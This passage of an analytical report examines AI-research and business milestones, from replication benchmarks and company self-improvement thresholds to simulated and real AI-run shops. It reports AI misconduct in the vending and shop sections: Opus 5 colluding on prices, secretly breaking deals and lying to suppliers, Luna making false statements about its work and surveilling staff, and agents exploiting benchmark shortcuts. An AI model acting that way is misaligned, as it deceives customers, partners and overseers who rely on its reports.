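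None of these averages shows how many papers an agent replicated completely. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with a similar name, does report this, though for a wider range of sciences. It has 93 replication tasks in 12 research areas. The best of ten agent set-ups averaged a partial score of 59.08% but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). By the formula used earlier for OSWorld, it earned about 52% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. For 71 of the tasks, no set-up achieved a full reproduction.

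The Chinese news report *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (量子位, 2026) says the best agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, so weak or outdated models don't explain the low replication rate. Wu and colleagues found that agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were worst at validating the results. Validation matters in physics because, according to the news report, a simulation can produce the published number even though it uses the wrong physical model or stopped too early. A tester who compares only the final numbers would pass such a simulation.

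An agent should pass PaperBench if it reproduces all of a paper's main findings, whatever it scores on the rest. Requiring a perfect score would be unreasonable, because even a paper's original code is often incomplete or contains bugs. The grading trees already have separate items for agreement with results, so testers could report this without new runs. Given scores near 90%, agents have probably met this standard for some of the 20 papers. If so, they are about nine years ahead of the forecast's midpoint, though how often they meet the standard is unknown.

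### Starting from the authors' code

Replication is a different task when the agent gets a paper's code, because it doesn't have to understand the method well enough to rebuild it. In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the agent receives the code and data with a short description file, and must install the right software, run the program and answer questions about the output.

Agents have little room left to improve on this benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several other set-ups solved 38. As recently as October 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported a score of 26.7% for GPT-5 on the original version.

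Better models account for only part of this change. GPT-5 itself scores 84.6% on the corrected version when it runs in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, instead of the benchmark's scaffold, CORE-Agent. The same switch raises GPT-5.4 from 51% to 95%. But Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent and did slightly worse with Anthropic's scaffold, so a tester who used one scaffold for every model would have ranked the models incorrectly.

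High scores also exposed faults in the test. Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs and found 15 errors in the original tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. Some shortcuts let an agent read the answer in a file left over from the authors' own run. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal such problems. After the corrections, the best agents still scored close to 100%, and they did about as well on 19 tasks mainly from physics and engineering.

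Someone relying on these agents would still have to check their work. In repeated runs, five agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was only 32%, and it was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even so, in a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, an agent's help roughly halved the time people needed to reproduce the results.

A pass on CORE-Bench shows that the agent can rerun an experiment, including any bugs in the original code. If the original program accidentally tested a model on its training data, the agent will reproduce the inflated score. An agent that writes its own code from the paper might get a lower score and expose the mistake, but PaperBench would then mark its result as a failure to match.

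The survey doesn't specify whether the agent gets the code. It requires a replication to meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which accepted reports based on either the original code or new implementations. With the code, agents can clearly do the computing part of the milestone, but the Challenge also expected a written assessment of whether the paper's claims held up, which CORE-Bench doesn't test. Some benchmarks provide only part of the code. AutoExperiment, which *NatureBench* (2026) describes, hides more and more of it, so a tester can see how much an agent needs.

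### Sending AI-written papers to reviewers

The survey's other research milestone is to run a new study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. This year AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. But no program can decide whether a machine-learning experiment was fair or worth doing, so developers have turned to the reviewers who judge papers written by people.

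Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran the best-known test in early 2025. With the organisers' consent, it submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written but not which ones. Sakana's staff gave the system the workshop's broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger batch, but did not edit them. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had agreed to do.

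This falls well short of the survey's milestone. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana's own reviewers thought none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The staff's choice of papers also counts as human help, because judging which ideas have worked is a large part of research.

Another company, Intology, came closer a few months later, when its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language processing. People still gave minor help by making the figures and tidying the formatting. One accepted paper doesn't establish a success rate unless the developer also reports how many papers the system wrote and how many were rejected.

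Both systems are well over a year old, so they are a poor guide to what current agents could get accepted. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's Owen gives an early "no". But an agent could write one good paper and still be far from automating AI research, which is a much broader task.

### Whether acceptance is a sound pass mark

One paper's acceptance is weak evidence of its quality, because reviewers often disagree. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

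Because acceptance decisions are noisy, a developer can also raise its chance of getting a paper accepted by submitting more of them. If an agent writes mediocre papers, each with an independent 10% chance of acceptance, and its developer submits ten, the chance that at least one is accepted is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The developer can then announce an accepted paper even though the agent's work has not improved.

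Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so a well-written paper with invented or faulty results may pass. They also don't know what question the agent was given. The survey requires a study that bears on that question, but an agent that switched to an easier one without saying so could still write an acceptable paper.

AI has made papers much easier to produce. arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that these submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

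A large group can easily avoid the limit. As the science blogger telescoper (2026) points out, it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have, and that rejected papers count towards it. The objection has some force, because the limit is the same for a researcher who uses AI to do good work more quickly as for someone producing filler.

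These figures don't show how many papers agents wrote alone. arXiv forbids listing an AI tool as an author, and a paper whose author used AI to polish the English counts the same as one whose author handed over the whole study. Appearing on arXiv also doesn't count as a pass, because its moderators don't carry out peer review. arXiv now expects computer-science review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere first. If conferences face a similar surge in submissions, their reviewers will have less time for each paper, and acceptance will become a less reliable measure just as more developers want to use it.

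Peer review could still be part of a good test. A tester could give an agent 20 research questions it didn't choose and, with the organisers' consent, submit every paper it wrote, mixed in with human papers on the same questions. Someone would also rerun each paper's code on a fresh machine, as PaperBench does. If the venue accepts a quarter of human papers, an agent whose papers were equally good would average five acceptances, but would often get three or seven by chance. A more precise estimate would take hundreds of papers, each needing several reviewers, and reviewers are already short of time.

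## Company goals and safety thresholds for automated AI research

An AI company that promises to automate its own research has a stake in the result, unlike conference reviewers, who usually have none in whether an AI-written paper is accepted. The company builds the agent, defines the milestone and decides whether the agent has reached it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met a research goal, and Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

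### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the company's goal of having an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had a research intern, which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a low bar because the definition allows human direction and specifies no cost or success rate, so a handful of successes might be enough. On that reading, the claim is probably true, given agents' recent scores on PaperBench.

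Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the second figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

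Less direct but perhaps more telling evidence is that OpenAI researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and a team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting has stopped. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Agents have apparently become good at fixing broken experiments, although this is usually a smaller job than a task lasting several days.

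The success rates come closest to testing the definition. OpenAI used a judge agent to classify researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, which is compatible with "under human direction". OpenAI's written account doesn't include a success rate for tasks that take a few days, the hardest part of the definition.

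Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The objection is fair, although OpenAI also published findings that weaken its own case, such as the number of interventions. The company calls the measurements preliminary and says it released them to inform public debate and encourage other developers to publish theirs. It also thinks the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

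OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) under human supervision. Harvey takes this to mean handling entire research projects. An intern mainly lacks responsibility for deciding what is worth doing. In September, people at OpenAI still set the priorities and chose which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. A test of the 2028 goal would have to specify how many of these decisions the system must take over, because "human supervision" could mean approving a budget once a month or choosing every experiment.

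### The November study

On 18 November OpenAI published a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its headline results count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Tasks | Period | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
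| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

OpenAI's researchers actually gave these tasks to agents, so the tasks resemble real work more closely than a benchmark does. But the hours are estimates, because unlike in RE-Bench, nobody timed a person doing each task. If the estimates are too high, some of the "two-to-four-hour" tasks would take a person less than two hours.

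OpenAI updated its methodology for the November comparison, so these rates aren't comparable with the September ones. The September method left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can make such estimates inaccurate. If an agent clearly succeeded at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly failed at 40, and the judge couldn't classify the other 20, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

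A larger difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices may have changed between March and October. If $m_c$ is the share of tasks in category $c$ and $s_c$ is the success rate in that category, the overall success rate is $\sum_c m_c s_c$. Its change from March to October splits into two parts:

$$\Delta S = \sum_c m_c^{\text{Mar}}\left(s_c^{\text{Oct}} - s_c^{\text{Mar}}\right) + \sum_c s_c^{\text{Oct}}\left(m_c^{\text{Oct}} - m_c^{\text{Mar}}\right)$$

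The first sum is the improvement on the March mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of the change in the mix, which can be large. For example, suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, at 79%, and serving code, at 25%. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall rate rises from 30% to 52% even though the agents haven't improved.

The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, and harder work would hide some of the agents' progress. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Running the March and October models on the same old tasks would separate changes in capability from changes in task difficulty much better, since researchers may pick easier or harder tasks even within one category.

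Outsiders can check whether OpenAI's conclusions follow from its published numbers, but they can't read the sessions because they contain confidential research. OpenAI could let an independent auditor grade a random sample of them and publish how often the auditor and the judge agree. When Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for ClawBench, the judge and the human reviewers passed none of the same GPT-5.4 runs.

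The median respondent among 101 staff surveyed in the study would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that the agents make each remaining person about $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ times as productive. This estimate is rough at best, because the trade was hypothetical.

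Researchers in interviews complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's reported contribution is more interesting for the 2028 goal than the 46%, because having useful ideas distinguishes a researcher from an intern. The claim would be stronger evidence if OpenAI described the insights and the agent's part in them.

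### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Milestones like these also appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A framework describes a capability level and lists the safeguards the company plans to have in place once a model reaches it. Frameworks include automated research because it could make every other risk arrive sooner. If AI development suddenly became several times as fast, safety teams and governments would have less time to respond to each new model.

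OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement:

| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

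OpenAI changed its standards for monitoring, alignment and security in 2026, and the wording of these levels may have changed as well.

An intern is less help than a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI could meet its September goal without reaching the High threshold. But the two differ in degree, and no benchmark measures the difference directly. In 2025, OpenAI's assessments drew on tests such as PaperBench and a set of 20 problems that had each delayed one of its projects by at least a day. A model that fails such tests is unlikely to match a good engineer. Passing them is weaker evidence that it does, because how much an assistant helps also depends on how people work with it.

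OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, not self-improvement, but the case still gives some idea of what a threshold does in practice. On 7 August, after early evidence of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that one group of training workloads devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that other models' share of the same workloads grew by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so a threshold meant to slow AI research as a whole would have to limit more than a single model.

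### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if the company's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with automation.

The acceleration condition is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

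"Double" here means two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years give $9 \times 9 = 81$, so progress at double the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the ninefold increase to 18-fold would give only $\log 18 / \log 9 \approx 1.3$ times the normal rate.

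Doubling researchers' productivity also doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power and time. An earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

### From a staff survey to a crossed threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers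 to such questions.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

One reason to ask staff is that, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by then, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Another is that the threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's research, which no fixed set of tasks can measure. Employees at least see the real work, but they have little to compare it with, since nobody can observe how fast the same team would have gone this year without AI.

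In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

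METR had seen the private version as part of an 11-week investigation, in which it also examined internal data on models, staffing and computing power and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

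The threshold lies well inside these ranges, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The choice of baseline matters about as much as the measurements. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which would easily satisfy the policy's condition that automation plausibly plays a substantial part. It is less certain whether the same acceleration applies to research without clear right answers.

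METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Although the public can't repeat METR's check, it is much better than the one OpenAI's research-intern announcement offered.

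Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the amendment, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

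Deciding on the basis of expectations helps because security projects take months, and a company that waits for proof may finish them too late. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because no benchmark result could have shown in November that Anthropic was wrong about its future models. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, since a company preparing to sell shares may want to look advanced but risks lawsuits if its prospectus understates a danger.

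### What follows when a company crosses a threshold

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. For this level of capability, Anthropic plans to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models
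- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its findings in risk reports, which at least one independent expert reviews

The policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. It says developers should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that their own employees, up to the chief executive, couldn't misuse them. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

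The argument has some force, but every leading developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The blogger thezvi makes a narrower complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that the company's August report conceded several objections but left its conclusions unchanged. Some people inside the companies share the worry about pace. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

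On 30 November Anthropic went further than the measures in its policy. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Holding back a release helps directly with most risks, such as criminals misusing a model. It does less about automated research, because the agents that speed up Anthropic's work run inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model called Model 2, but wasn't slowing development broadly.

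Anthropic has acknowledged that rules about individual models may not be enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the company's plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Such a framework would need a measure of speed that outsiders can check, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much reasonable measures can differ.

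## Earning money from freelance projects and a shop

OpenAI and Anthropic judged their own research milestones, partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. A milestone for earning money is easier to check, because customers decide whether to pay and a bank statement records the amount.

The best-known milestone of this sort comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed a replacement for Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. In the new test, an AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve some decisions,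 open the bank account and sign the contracts. Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away.

### What $1 million would prove

The test combines dozens of abilities in one number, so nobody has to write a checklist or weight its items. The number is also hard to fake, because an agent can't change the account balance by telling its owner that the shop is thriving.

The wording is still ambiguous. An agent that starts with $100,000 and sells $1 million of goods at a 5% profit has made $1 million in revenue, but it ends with only $150,000. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a later version from Suleyman, in which the agent must take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million". This makes the final balance the measure, but the reported version has no deadline. Hackaday, a technology site, objected that a simple program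 could pass by picking mutual funds and waiting. At a return of 7% a year, that would take 34 years.

Hackaday also pointed out that most people would fail the test. An ordinary competent shopkeeper doesn't come close to multiplying money by ten in a few months, so an agent's failure is weak evidence that it can't run a business.

Success could also be luck. Suppose an agent has no skill and makes only fair bets, so that on average it ends with the $100,000 it started with. If it can't go into debt, its chance $p$ of finishing with at least $1 million is limited by

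$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 \le 100{,}000, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le 0.1$$

A gambler can reach that limit by staking everything on one fair bet at nine to one. Putting an online shop's whole budget into one fashionable product is a similar gamble. Three successes in three independent attempts would be much more convincing, because a gambler would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving them. The tester would need $300,000 and several months to run this test.

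The agent also can't legally own the shop, so a person has to hold the account and answer for what the agent does. That person will want to approve the larger decisions. If they reject three bad products before approving a good one, some of the profit is due to human judgement. Money earned by deceiving customers also counts as much as any other money. Suleyman wanted a public discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone let such a system operate in real markets.

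### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, avoids the cost of repeated attempts by simulating the business. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and a 12-slot vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent can search the web, email suppliers, check its balance and storeroom, and keep notes. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices.

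A language model writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about their products. The simulation calculates sales by adjusting a product's normal daily sales for price, weekday, season, weather and the variety on offer. Suppose a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%. At $2.40 the machine sells 7 cans. If a can costs $1 wholesale, the daily profit falls only from $10 to $9.80, so a rough guess at the price loses little profit. Each decision in Vending-Bench is easy like this one, but it is hard to keep making sensible decisions for months.

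A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine, and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. Four of the nine models finished with less than $500 on average. Net worth included unsold stock, which made agents that bought too much look more successful than they were. Only one of the two best models' ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

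The breakdowns usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the supplier's stated arrival date, the agent would tell its helper to fill the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with a deadline of one second. For about 1,300 messages, OpenAI's o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of using them.

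Running out of memory doesn't explain this well. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its working memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on the cash they have at the end. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI.

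In results from July 2026, three models ran competing simulated vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because that estimate is for a machine without these rivals.

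In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, as *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports. Competitors in the United States cannot legally agree on a minimum price, so in a real shop Opus 5 would have failed the "legally" part of Suleyman's test even if it had kept its agreements. The balance alone does not show any of this. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, argues that final outcomes show little about why an agent succeeded, and describes newer simulations that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

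### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods in Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop consisting of a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

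The shop lost money, often through basic mistakes. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also claimed for a while to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

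The second phase went better. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The better models don't fully explain the improvement, because Anthropic made many other changes at the same time. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts this last change among the most useful. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

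Adding a second agent as chief executive probably helped less. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

People still did a good deal of the work. They delivered the goods, and Claudius couldn't pay for purchases by itself, so it always had to check with a person first. An employee also stopped both agents from signing a contract to fix the future price of onions, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Wall Street Journal journalists got their own machine, they persuaded it to give away its entire stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The profits of the second phase therefore depended partly on fairly friendly customers.

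Andon Labs found a sensible way to account for physical help. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's staff would restock them at an agent's request for a fee. The fee makes this help a business cost, as it would be for a human owner. It doesn't account for free help that rescues an agent from a mistake, such as the legal advice Claudius received about onions, so a profit figure should come with a list of such interventions.

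### A shop and a café with staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 (the same starting capital as in Suleyman's test), a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, and forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely.

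Early figures supported what the founders had said. Good Morning America reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of it, while the rent was around $7,500 a month. At that rate, $100,000 would cover only 13 months of rent even if Luna bought nothing, and the full lease would cost $270,000. If goods sell for twice what they cost, the shop needs $15,000 of sales a month just to pay the rent. Andon Labs gave Luna the lease, so some of the loss is weak evidence of the agent's ability.

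Andon Market was still losing money in September, although Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that its employees were satisfied. More worryingly, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna made false statements about what it had done, surveilled staff and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Two details make this less of a milestone. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

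Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, started with about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It did worse at running the café day to day. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. On some days it failed to order bread. Andon Labs attributes these mistakes to Mona losing track of an order once the record drops out of its working memory.

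By November, set-up costs no longer explained much of the café's failure to make a profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. Many cafés run by people lose money too, so a human manager with the same premises and budget would be a useful comparison.

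### Freelance projects

A freelancer's work can be judged separately from the business around it, whereas a shop can fail because of its location. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for judging freelance work in this way, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed together. Its 240 projects include product designs, animated advertisements, architectural plans and data visualisations.

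Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The researchers advertised for work samples in 43 of Upwork's 64 categories and recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them existing projects for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the freelancer's finished result. The freelancers also reported how long the work had taken and what it had cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the projects were worth $143,991 in total.

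Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming because judges couldn't easily assess it on their web platform. Agents are fairly good at this work, so excluding it makes the benchmark harder than Upwork. The researchers also left out work that involves talking to the client or waiting to see results, which makes the benchmark easier. The briefs make it easier too, because each comes from someone who had already finished the job and so contains what the agent needs, whereas real clients often leave something out.

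Three people compare each result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the early work failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every result the judges had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

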